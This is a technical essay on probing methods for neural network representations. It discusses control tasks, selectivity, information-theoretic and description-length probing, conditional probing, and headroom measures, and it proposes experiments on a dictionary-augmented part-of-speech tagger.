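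Li and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. All three methods learned far fewer random labels on the reset copy than on GPT-2, so this accuracy must also depend on the vectors.

Defenders of control tasks can answer that Hewitt and Liang never needed that assumption, because their comparison of layers relies on the same linear probe learning random labels more easily from some vectors than from others. Their abstract is easy to misread on this point, since it describes control tasks as ones that "can only be learned by the probe itself". This is true in the sense that the network cannot have encoded labels drawn at random after its training, but the network can still make words, and therefore their labels, easier or harder to identify.

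Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the vectors. Higher selectivity for DsDs than for the base tagger could mean that the DsDs vectors contain more grammatical information, or that individual words have become harder to recognise from them. Reporting both accuracies, not just the difference, would show which had changed.

### Selectivity in recent studies

Despite these objections, the method is still common. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) used it as a routine check before their main experiments in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*. Their probe reached 96% on parts of speech and 63% on random labels, and they considered this selectivity of 33 points high enough to proceed.

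Control tasks can also show that a probe's high accuracy is meaningless. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether a probe could predict an object's colour from the vectors of six language models. The correct colour was among the probe's ten best guesses at least 82% of the time in every model, but there were only about eight colours to choose from, and probes trained on random labels did just as well.

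Aduah and Meyer built a control task for part-of-speech tagging in six African languages, using a probe with 50 hidden units. Across the models' best layers, selectivity ranged from −0.82 to 7.62 for Igbo and from 30.87 to 43.13 for isiXhosa. They attribute Igbo's low values to the small amount of text from its language family in the models' training data.

Differences in vocabulary may be at least as important. isiXhosa combines prefixes, stem and suffixes into long words, so a test text probably contains many words that the probe never met in training. The probe cannot predict the random labels of those words, which lowers accuracy on the control task and raises selectivity. The result for AfriBERTa fits this explanation particularly well. Its training data included no isiXhosa, yet its selectivity for the language was 30.87, higher than that of any of the seven models in any of the other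 five languages. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the vectors encode the property, but a test set with many new words can also raise selectivity.

Aduah and Meyer did not use control tasks for classifying news articles, where each label belongs to a whole text, or for recognising names, which often span several words. They compared the trained models with untrained networks instead. Other researchers have assigned random labels to units other than single words. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) assigned them to pairs and triples of words when probing for how often they occur together. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigned them to positions in a model's written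 reasoning, because a probe might otherwise succeed by learning that some positions lead to correct answers more often than others.

### Why an ordinary control task does not suit the tagger

Dictionary membership, like a control label, is fixed for each word type. But control labels are assigned at random, so a probe cannot predict them for new words, whereas it can use a new word's spelling to predict whether the word is in the dictionary.

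For this reason, an ordinary control task would add little to the membership probe. Plank and Klerke tested their probe on word types that were absent from its training folds. On such words, any probe's accuracy on random labels is at chance, so selectivity is the accuracy on real labels minus chance. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) left out control tasks for the same reason in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They probed language models for how often a letter occurs in a word, and no word appeared in both the training and the test data.

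The membership probe has only 65 parameters, so it could memorise very little. Its scores are hard to interpret because the dictionary has real regularities. For example, related forms tend to be listed together.

### A dictionary with random membership

Those regularities would disappear if chance decided which words the dictionary lists. The randomness has to enter before the tagger's training, so that it can affect the tagger's weights. An experiment could work as follows:

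1. Collect all word types that occur in the tagger's training text and have a dictionary entry.
2. Flip a coin for each. On heads, keep the entry. On tails, delete it from both Wiktionary and UniMorph.
3. Train DsDs with the remaining entries, and the base tagger without a dictionary.
4. Train a membership probe on the character-based vectors of nine tenths of these words, and test it on the rest.

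The probe is tested on words that were left out of its own training but occur in the tagger's training text. A dictionary entry for a word that never occurs in that text could not change any of the tagger's weights, so the probe would have nothing to detect.

*Allenavo* and *allenate* each get their own coin flip, so a shared lemma no longer helps the probe. Length, frequency and spelling don't help either. The base tagger's vectors do not depend on the coin flips, so a probe on them should be right about 50% of the time. If the probe did reliably better on the DsDs vectors, those vectors would have to contain information about which words had entries, and that information could only have come from training with the dictionary.

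Plank and Klerke nearly had the necessary taggers. Some of the small dictionaries in their experiment on dictionary size were random samples. Comparing the sampled words with other words from the full dictionary would already be a test in which membership is random. But the two groups would be very unequal in size, and some sampled words may not occur in the training text.

The effect could be small. With 3,000 test predictions, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is

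$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{3000}} \approx 0.009$$

or 0.9 percentage points, so a single result of 51% would mean little. It would be better to repeat the coin flips, for example ten times, and train a new DsDs tagger on each set. One can then probe every tagger for its own set of labels and for the other nine. The other nine are control tasks in Hewitt and Liang's sense, because that tagger never received them, and they show how much scores vary by luck. Without any trace of the dictionary, a tagger's own labels would be the easiest of the ten to predict in about one case in ten. If this happened for five or more of the ten taggers, luck would be a poor explanation, with a probability of roughly 0.2%.

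### Interpreting the outcomes

If the probe succeeds on DsDs and stays at chance on the base tagger, that would be much better evidence than the original membership scores that the dictionary influences the character-based vectors. It would still not show that grammatical content reaches them, since the probe may only detect that listed words train the character-level LSTM less.

The same taggers could help to distinguish these explanations. Since coin flips determined which words kept their dictionary entries, the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. A probe could be trained to predict parts of speech and then tested on new words from each group. If it did worse on the words that kept their entries, the tagger had probably relied on the dictionary for those words and learned less from their spelling. If it did better on them, grammatical information from the entries had probably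 reached their vectors.

If the probe also succeeded on the base tagger across several sets of coin flips, the procedure would have to contain an error. Flipping one coin per lemma and then splitting that lemma's forms between training and test folds would be enough to cause this.

The membership probe may well fail on both taggers even if the dictionary influences the spelling component. For the probe to succeed, the character-level LSTM would have to give an arbitrary half of the words recognisably different vectors, although it uses the same weights for all of them. It can learn something regular much more easily. Suppose that 200 verbs end in *-avo* and 100 keep their entries. If those entries help the LSTM to learn that *-avo* marks a verb, the vectors of all 200 verbs change in much the same way, and the probe would find no difference between the two halves. A null result would therefore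 be evidence against a linearly detectable trace of individual entries, but it would not show whether the LSTM had learned regular, spelling-related information from the dictionary.

To test for that kind of information, one could flip a coin for each ending instead of each word. In some taggers all verbs in *-avo* would keep their entries, and in others none would. One would then measure how well the character-based vectors in each group of taggers identify verbs in *-avo* that were in neither the dictionary nor the training text. If the results, averaged over many endings, were better in taggers that kept the entries, this would show that the character-level LSTM had learned something about spelling from the dictionary that carries over to new words. This would require more taggers than the first experiment, because a language has far fewer common endings than words.

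## Information content and ease of extraction

The membership probe did better on DsDs than on the base tagger, but the DsDs vectors almost certainly do not contain more information about the dictionary in the information-theoretic sense. The argument comes from Pimentel and colleagues, who also criticised control tasks in the same 2020 study.

### Entropy and mutual information

The *entropy* of a label $T$ is the uncertainty about it before we know anything else:

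$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t) \log_2 p(t)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label that never varies has an entropy of 0. The *conditional entropy* $H(T \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once we know a vector $R$. The *mutual information* is the difference:

$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

In the made-up vocabulary used earlier, a dictionary lists 300 of 500 short words and 100 of 500 long ones. That is 40% of all the words, so the entropy of membership is 0.97 bits. The dictionary lists 60% of the short words, which leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty, and 20% of the long ones, which leaves 0.72. The average is 0.85, so a word's length provides 0.12 bits of information about membership.

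If a vector gets the length right for only 80% of the words, the information drops to 0.04 bits. The *data-processing inequality* states that processing can only ever have this effect or none. For any function $c$,

$$I(T; R) \geq I(T; c(R))$$

because anyone who has $R$ can compute $c(R)$ from it, and can therefore make every prediction that $c(R)$ allows.

A network computes its vectors from its input, so they cannot contain more information about any label than the input does. Pimentel and colleagues applied this to BERT, a language model that gives each word a vector based on the whole sentence. They also assumed that BERT never produces the same vector twice for different words or sentences. One could then, in principle, recover the sentence $S$ from its vectors, and the inequality holds in both directions:

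$$I(T; S) \geq I(T; \text{BERT}(S)) \geq I(T; S)$$

If different sentences always produce different vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. This assumption is mild, since there are vastly more possible vectors than sentences, although it ignores the limited precision of numbers in a computer.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that models like GPT-2 give different inputs different vectors with probability one, both at random starting weights and after any finite number of training steps. They compared about 5 billion pairs of inputs and found no two with the same vector. They also recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens from GPT-2's hidden vectors without error. They conclude that if a probe fails on such a model, it is not because the information is missing. Adi and colleagues'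 qualification that a property may not be encoded "in a useful way" is therefore important.

### No room for more information

The character-level LSTM computes a word's vector from its spelling, which also determines whether the word is in a given dictionary. The vector therefore cannot contain more information about membership than the spelling does. If distinct words get distinct vectors, the DsDs vectors contain all of this information, but so do those of the base tagger and of an untrained network.

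The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues does not cover LSTMs. However, it relies on the output varying smoothly with the weights, which is also true of an LSTM, so a similar result is likely. One can check by computing the vectors of the whole vocabulary and looking for duplicates. A tagger that represents all unfamiliar characters by one placeholder would produce identical vectors for words that differ only in those characters.

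The same reasoning applies to a word's possible parts of speech, which the dictionary also lists by spelling. So "DsDs encodes more" can only mean that the information is easier to extract.

The random dictionaries proposed earlier are an exception. A word's spelling carries no information about whether the word keeps its entry, but the DsDs vectors can contain this information because the dictionary influenced the weights that produce them. This does not violate the data-processing inequality, since the dictionary is an additional input rather than a fixed property of the spelling.

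### The experiment on BERT

Nobody knows the true probabilities in the formula for mutual information, so Pimentel and colleagues estimated them with probes. The *cross-entropy* of a probe $q$ is the average of $-\log_2 q(t \mid r)$ over the correct labels, and it has two parts:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \text{estimation error}$$

The error is never negative, so a probe with a lower cross-entropy gives a better estimate. They therefore argue for using the strongest probe available, because a simpler one adds error and leads the researcher to underestimate the information.

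They probed multilingual BERT for parts of speech in 11 languages. For each estimate they trained 50 neural networks with randomly chosen settings and kept the one that did best on validation data.

For comparison they used *control functions*, which remove information from the vectors instead of randomising the labels. Here they replaced BERT's vector for a word in context with one that is the same wherever the word occurs. One version used fastText embeddings, which are pretrained and take spelling into account. The other gave each word type a random vector, which at first only identified the word and was then adjusted in training. They call the difference in remaining uncertainty the *gain*, and it estimates what BERT's vectors add. The table gives results for six of the languages, in bits.

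| Language | Entropy of the tags | Remaining with BERT | Remaining with fastText | Remaining with word identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 |

BERT did better than fastText in only five of the 11 languages, and the largest gain, in Korean, was 8.8% of the tag entropy. In a second task, naming the grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better in every language, but by no more than 12.2%. Pimentel and colleagues take the small gains as a sign that most words are not very ambiguous, which makes part-of-speech tagging a poor test of what BERT encodes about sentences.

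Some of these results would be impossible if the probes measured mutual information exactly. One can recover the word from BERT's vector and look up its fastText embedding, so fastText cannot contain more information than BERT, yet it did better in six languages. It also did better than word identity in all 11, although a fastText embedding is computed from the word. These discrepancies are estimation errors caused by the probes' limited training data. A probe that receives only word identity has no basis for tagging a word absent from its training data, while fastText gives such a word a vector similar to those of related words.

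The experiment therefore measured ease of extraction as well as information. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this. They call looking for syntax in BERT's vectors "nonsensical" under their own definition, since the answer is known in advance, and they urge researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously instead.

The strongest possible probe for the tagger would recover a word's spelling from its vector and look it up in the dictionary. It would be right every time for DsDs, the base tagger and an untrained network, so comparing their scores would reveal nothing about any of them.

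### The shortest message

Ease of extraction can be defined by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) develops this into a method. Alice has the vectors and the labels, and Bob has only the vectors. If both have the same probe, Alice can send a label using $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gives that label. A label with probability 0.5 needs 1 bit, and one with probability 0.9 needs about 0.15.

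But Bob does not have a trained probe, and sending him one would cost bits too. The *online code* avoids this by having both of them train it as the labels arrive:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, starting weights and training procedure, and on how to divide the data into blocks.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first block without a probe. With $K$ possible labels, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
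3. Both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far. They obtain identical weights.
4. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has all the labels.

Let $n_1$ be the number of labels in the first of $m$ blocks, and let $q_i$ be the probe after training on the first $i$ blocks. The total length is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{i=2}^{m} \; \sum_{j \text{ in block } i} \bigl(-\log_2 q_{i-1}(y_j \mid x_j)\bigr)$$

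where $x_j$ is the vector of item $j$ and $y_j$ its label. Voita and Titov ended their first block at 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount each time. No one sends an actual message, since the researcher only has to add up the costs.

Suppose Alice wants to tell Bob which of 800 words are in a dictionary. Vectors A and B both allow a probe trained on all 800 words to classify new words with 90% accuracy, but with A it gets there sooner. Assume that a probe with 90% accuracy also gives each of its guesses a probability of 0.9, and likewise for other accuracies. A label then costs an average of

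$$-0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 0.1 = 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

| Words sent | Accuracy with A | Bits with A | Accuracy with B | Bits with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | no probe yet | 100 | no probe yet | 100 |
| 101–200 | 80% | 72 | 60% | 97 |
| 201–400 | 90% | 94 | 70% | 176 |
| 401–800 | 90% | 188 | 80% | 289 |
| Total | | 454 | | 662 |

An ordinary probing experiment would give 90% for both. The code is 208 bits shorter with A because the probe needs fewer examples to find the pattern.

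Voita and Titov also used a *variational code*, in which Alice sends the probe's weights, at no more precision than necessary, and then the labels. A complicated probe makes this message longer. The two codes gave similar results.

### Results against random labels and random networks

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 consists of ELMo's character-based word vectors, the closest counterpart to the vectors Plank and Klerke probed. Code lengths are given in kilobits for the online code.

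| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random labels | Code length, real tags | Code length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe learned the random labels better than the real tags, but the random labels took far more bits to transmit. They also needed a larger probe, as the variational code, which removes unneeded units, kept 214 and 137 units in the two hidden layers for the random labels and 33 and 49 for the real tags.

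Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on layer 0. Accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy changed with the probe's random seed, while their ranking by code length did not.

In another experiment, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained layer 0 and replaced the layers above it with random ones. The probe's part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% for the trained layer 1 and 95.7% for the random one, but the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. Layer 0 alone needed 462 kilobits. Voita and Titov conclude that random layers gain at most half as much from context as trained ones. For layer 1, this is true of the compression ratio, but the random layer saved 168 kilobits relative to layer 0, which is 62% of the 270 saved by the trained layer.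 A random network evidently makes a good deal of information easier to extract.

Description length has its own weakness because it depends on the amount of data. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, measured it for the same three layers of ELMo. Layer 0 had the shortest code with 461 examples but by far the longest with 474,838, when layer 1 had the shortest. They recommend choosing a target loss in advance and counting how many examples a probe needs to reach it. With their target, layer 1 needed about 238,000 examples and layer 2 about 475,000, while layer 0 did not reach it.

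### Simple or complex probes

Those who favour simple probes want to know what a network has done with its input. A powerful probe can do much of the processing itself, so its success is weak evidence about the network. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an encrypted document, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable text because the definition of mutual information ignores the effort of decoding. The readable text is still more useful because it needs no decoding. Pimentel and colleagues conclude from the data-processing inequality that probing is not meaningful, whereas Hewitt and colleagues conclude that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". They treat the choice of probe as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property, for example that a weighted sum can reveal it.

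Those who favour complex probes object that limiting a probe's complexity is arbitrary. Networks are not generally trained to make grammatical categories linearly separable, so a linear probe may miss a property that is present in another form. Pimentel and colleagues think this happened with ELMo. If only a simple probe finds a difference between two layers, the information may be present in both but easier to extract from one.

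Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, argue that preferring either accuracy or simplicity leads to absurd results if taken far enough. Choosing a probe only for accuracy turns probing into ordinary tagger development, while choosing only for simplicity makes vectors that merely identify the word look better than BERT, because a very simple probe can use little else. They recommend plotting the best accuracy at each level of complexity. When they measured complexity by the size of a linear probe's weights, fastText and word identity still beat BERT on parts of speech at every level in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, which they attribute to the task being too easy. On full grammatical analysis of sentences, BERT had the best overall score in four of five languages, all but Marathi. They also note that variational description length depends on which weights the researcher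 assumes in advance to be likely, so it doesn't remove the need for a choice.

Pimentel, the lead author of the original argument, has since revised it. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) note that mutual information assumes an observer who already knows the true probabilities. They replace it with the information that a learner can extract after seeing a given number of examples. For such a learner, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so processing can make a vector more informative. In English, probes on random word vectors slowly approached the results for fastText as the data increased, as one would expect if both contain the same information but it is harder to extract from the random vectors. Pimentel and Cotterell prefer these learning curves to description length, which keeps growing as more labels are added.

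Researchers are still studying how information content relates to ease of extraction. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes the rule that deterministic processing cannot add information as an apparent paradox, and proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

The choice between simple and complex probes may matter less in practice than the debate suggests. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, mentions a few studies in which complex probes were more accurate but ranked networks in the same order as simple ones, although ranking by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse the order. *Understanding AI from the Inside* advises researchers to prefer simple probes, compare them with probes on random representations, consider description length, and be cautious when only a nonlinear probe succeeds.

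Much of the disagreement over which probe to use disappears once the question is clear. A strong probe is better for estimating how much information a vector contains, but we already know this for the tagger. How accessible the information is depends on what has to extract it, which in the tagger is the sentence-level LSTM. Each LSTM unit starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs. Plank and Klerke's logistic regression also computes a weighted sum, so it is a reasonable choice, although the LSTM can combine many such sums and may be able to use patterns that the probe cannot.

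### Measuring ease of extraction in the tagger

In Plank and Klerke's experiment, training with the dictionary arranged the character-based vectors so that a logistic regression trained on nine tenths of the words could usually predict more accurately whether the rest were in the dictionary. This is a narrower finding than that dictionary information has reached the vectors, but the difference between the taggers could still matter to the layers above. Plank and Klerke trained the probe on only one amount of data, so their scores do not show how quickly it learned.

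The online code would show this without any new taggers, apart from an untrained network for comparison. Forms of the same lemma should again stay together, here in the same block. Code length also depends on the order of the words, so one should average over several random orders. If the dictionary lists 30% of the words, a code based only on that share needs 0.88 bits per word, and a vector helps only to the extent that it reduces the code length below this figure.

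The untrained vectors probably already contain all the information, so any shortening of the code after training measures how training rearranged it. If the code for membership took 0.80 bits per word with untrained vectors, 0.75 with the base tagger and 0.65 with DsDs, ordinary training would have made membership somewhat easier to extract, and training with the dictionary considerably easier. If the untrained network had the shortest code, DsDs might have a shorter code than the base tagger only because its LSTM had changed less.

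Differences in word length and frequency can shorten the code just as they can raise the F1 score, so the words still need to be matched for both. The same calculation with parts of speech as labels would be more relevant to tagging. Because 5,000 sentences contain a limited number of word types and rankings can change with the amount of data, it would be best to publish the whole learning curve and the number of labelled words that each set of vectors needs to reach a chosen accuracy.

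## What a layer adds beyond a simpler source

Some of what a membership probe finds in the tagger's vectors is also available from simpler sources, such as word length. Researchers usually allow for this by probing the simpler source separately and subtracting its score. Hewitt and colleagues showed that this subtraction can hide what a layer contributes, and proposed giving the probe the layer's vectors and the simpler source together.

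### Usable information

Their method builds on a definition from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), which measures how much a particular family of probes can learn about a label from a vector. The family, written $\mathcal{V}$, might be all logistic regressions on 64 numbers. The uncertainty about a label $Y$ that remains when the best of these probes has the vector $R$ is

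$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\bigr]$$

Here $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that the probe $f$ gives to the correct label, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all words, and "inf" means the lowest average that the probes in the family can approach. *Usable information* is the amount by which the vector reduces the uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

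If the family contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing can create usable information. Suppose a vector consists of two numbers, each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is "yes" if they are equal. The two numbers determine the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The usable information for logistic regression is 0, because no weighted sum of the two numbers helps predict the label. If a network multiplies them, the product is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

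To estimate $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$, the researcher trains a probe and averages its loss on test data. For a numerical label and probes that minimise squared error, usable information equals the variance of the label times $R^2$, the share of that variance that the probe explains.

The definition also requires that a probe be able to ignore its input, for example by setting the weights on it to zero. Usable information therefore cannot be negative, although an estimate of it from limited data can be.

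### Conditioning on a baseline

A made-up text shows how subtraction goes wrong. Suppose 40% of its tokens are "table", always a noun, 40% are "sing", always a verb, and 20% are "play", a noun half the time and a verb the other half. The uncertainty about the tag is 1 bit. A baseline vector that identifies the word leaves only "play" uncertain, an average of 0.2 bits per token, so the vector's usable information is 0.8 bits.

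A layer might output 1 for "play" as a noun, −1 for "play" as a verb, and 0 for the other two words. This determines the tag of "play" but leaves 1 bit of uncertainty for each of the remaining 80% of tokens, so the layer's usable information is only 0.2 bits. Subtracting the baseline gives −0.6 bits, even though the layer contains exactly the information the baseline lacks. A probe that receives both vectors can tag every token correctly, which is 0.2 bits better than the baseline alone.

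*Conditional probing* measures this improvement. For a baseline $B$ and a layer $R$, it estimates

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, R)$$

The symbol for this *conditional usable information* is $I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid B)$.

The researcher trains one probe on the baseline vector joined to the layer's vector, and another on the baseline vector joined to zeros in place of the layer's vector. The difference between their losses estimates what the layer adds beyond the baseline. Because both probes receive the baseline, the estimate doesn't rise when the layer repeats baseline information or fall when the layer omits it.

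Hewitt and colleagues point out that Pimentel and colleagues also subtracted one probe's result from another's to calculate BERT's "gain" over fastText, although they defined that gain as conditional information. The fact that BERT did worse than fastText in some languages therefore does not show that it had nothing to add.

Their own experiments used linear probes on English text. The baseline was each model's lowest layer, which does not depend on context. The table gives the results for ELMo's two upper layers, in bits.

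| Property | Layer 1, subtraction | Layer 2, subtraction | Layer 1, conditioning | Layer 2, conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 coarse tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Names | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, conditioning on the baseline halves the gap between the layers, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so much of what the second layer lacks is information the baseline already provides. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion, based on selectivity, that the first layer's advantage came partly from making words easier to identify.

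In theory, conditioning should never give a lower value than subtraction, because a probe that receives both vectors could ignore the baseline. In the table, however, it does for sentiment in layer 1 (0.17 against 0.18), so the estimation error there must be about 0.01 bits. The error is probably smaller for parts of speech, because every word has a tag while only whole sentences have a sentiment label, but a gap of 0.02 bits still calls for some caution.

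The effect is clearer in RoBERTa, a transformer with 12 layers above its word embeddings. The information about coarse tags falls by 20% between layer 4 and layer 12 when measured by subtraction (from 0.219 bits to 0.175), but by only 3% when measured by conditioning (from 0.226 to 0.219). The upper layers evidently keep the information about a word's part of speech that comes from its context and lose some of the information that comes from the word itself. Conditioning reduced the loss only moderately for grammatical relations and did not change the pattern for names and sentiment.

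Conditional probing does not require a particular type of probe. Hewitt and colleagues note that it also works with description length, so one could compare how many bits it takes to send the labels using the baseline alone with how many it takes using both vectors.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A gain of 0.2 bits is hard to judge without knowing how much there was to gain. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore places a probe's score between two reference points. The *floor* is the best score that some simpler information $O$ allows, and the *ceiling* is the best score that the model's full input $I$ allows. For a numerical target $T$, they are

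$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\text{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

The distance between them is the *headroom*. If a probe on the model's vectors reaches $R^2$, the share of the headroom it recovers is

$$U = \frac{R^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}$$

Only a probe score above the floor set by the simpler source is evidence that the vectors contain something more. A probe can also score below that floor, since the vectors may have lost some of the simpler source's information.

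Garg tested the method on a task where both limits can be calculated exactly. A meta-analysis combines several studies of the same effect. Each study reports an estimate and its sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the true effects also differ from study to study with a hidden variance $\tau^2$. Precise studies deserve more weight, but how much more depends on $\tau^2$. Small transformers learned to estimate the overall effect, and a probe then predicted the total precision of the studies from their vectors:

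$$T = \log \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

The floor uses only the sampling variances. The ceiling also uses the reported estimates, since a model can infer $\tau^2$ from their spread. The experiment then moved from data dominated by the hidden variance to data dominated by sampling error. The table shows the results for the largest model.

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
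| Probe's $R^2$ | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

On the original data, the share is (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78. On the shifted data, it is (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82. The model's vectors therefore contained about the same share of the information available in the input. The raw score fell because the input contained less information, not because the vectors captured less of it.

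Headroom can shrink because the floor rises, when the target hardly depends on the hidden quantity, or because the ceiling falls, when the data contain little information about that quantity. Here the ceiling accounts for most of the change. Conditional probing would not have shown this. In a version of the experiment with only linear probes, the gain from adding the model's vectors to the sampling variances fell from 0.58 to 0.31, even though it was 95% of the headroom both times.

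The share measures only what a probe can recover from the vectors, so a stable share does not mean that the model predicted well after the shift. The model's prediction error rose twelvefold, from 3% above an ideal predictor's error to about twice that predictor's error. Some of the increase was unavoidable, because the ideal predictor is given $\tau^2$ and the model is not.

Very different scores can also turn out to be similar under this method. When Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, $R^2$ was 0.81 on one data set and 0.57 on another. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the model recovered 57% and 52% of the headroom.

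### Four claims about language models

Garg then re-examined four well-known claims about what language models represent. For three of them, the floor came from classifiers trained on the same kind of labelled examples as the original probes, but given only *n-grams* (short sequences of letters or words) from the text. In principle, the text contains everything the model received, so these floors measure what a simple classifier can learn from wording. The headroom is what the model adds, through knowledge from its training or through computation.

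The recovered shares are approximate. The true ceiling is unknown in these three cases, and Garg set it to 1. If that is too high, the recovered share is too small. A better text classifier, however, would raise the floor and lower the share.

**Geography and dates.** In *Language models represent space and time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2 to predict the locations of places and the dates of people, creative works and news headlines. The table compares the probes' $R^2$ on the 7 and 70 billion parameter models with a floor based on spelling.

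| Target | Spelling floor | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B | Share, 7B | Share, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

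The claim holds for places worldwide and in the US. Spelling accounts for half to two thirds of the raw score, but the probes recover most of the rest. Llama-2 evidently encodes where many places are. It may not have a map, though, because a probe might compute coordinates from simpler facts, such as the country a place is in. Gurnee and Tegmark were aware of this and also tested their probes on regions held out of training.

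For New York City, the spelling floor has a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. The larger model scores within that range and the smaller model scores below it. Names in this data set often contain a borough or a number, which a classifier can use without any other information about the city. The larger model's advantage may come from better use of these hints rather than from the kind of spatial model of a city that Gurnee and Tegmark suggested larger models may form. For dates, the results are good for entertainment but weak for the smaller model on headlines.

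**Othello boards.** In the board game Othello, placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs, so a square's colour may change many times. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on sequences of moves and reported in *Emergent world representations* that probes could recover the board from its vectors. Garg trained new probes on the released network and built a floor from who last played on each square and how long ago. This floor gives the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. It is right for 80% of squares, compared with 46% from always guessing the most common state.

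A linear probe for black, white or empty reached 74%, which is below the floor, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. A nonlinear probe reached 89%, or 45% of the headroom. *Emergent linear representations in world models of self-supervised sequence models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) introduced the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", assigned from the viewpoint of the player to move. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99%, or 92% of the headroom above a floor of 81%.

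The difference has the same cause as in the example of the two numbers. To get from "mine" to "black", a probe has to combine the square's owner with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum cannot do. The difference also appeared in conditional probing, where adding the network's vectors to the no-flip features barely changed linear accuracy on black and white but raised it by 18 percentage points on "mine" and "theirs". The claim that the network represents the board, including the effect of flips, is therefore well supported in the relative encoding. This is also the least uncertain of the four results, because the ceiling here is exactly 1.

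Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported in *The geometry of truth* that a direction in a model's vectors separates true statements from false ones, and that a probe trained on one set of statements works on others. On most of their data sets, a classifier that uses only the wording predicts truth at close to the chance rate of 50%, but on number comparisons its accuracy is 97% to 99%. A statement that begins "Ninety-five is larger than" is nearly always true, so the classifier can succeed without comparing the numbers, and we learn little about the model from high probe scores within those data sets.

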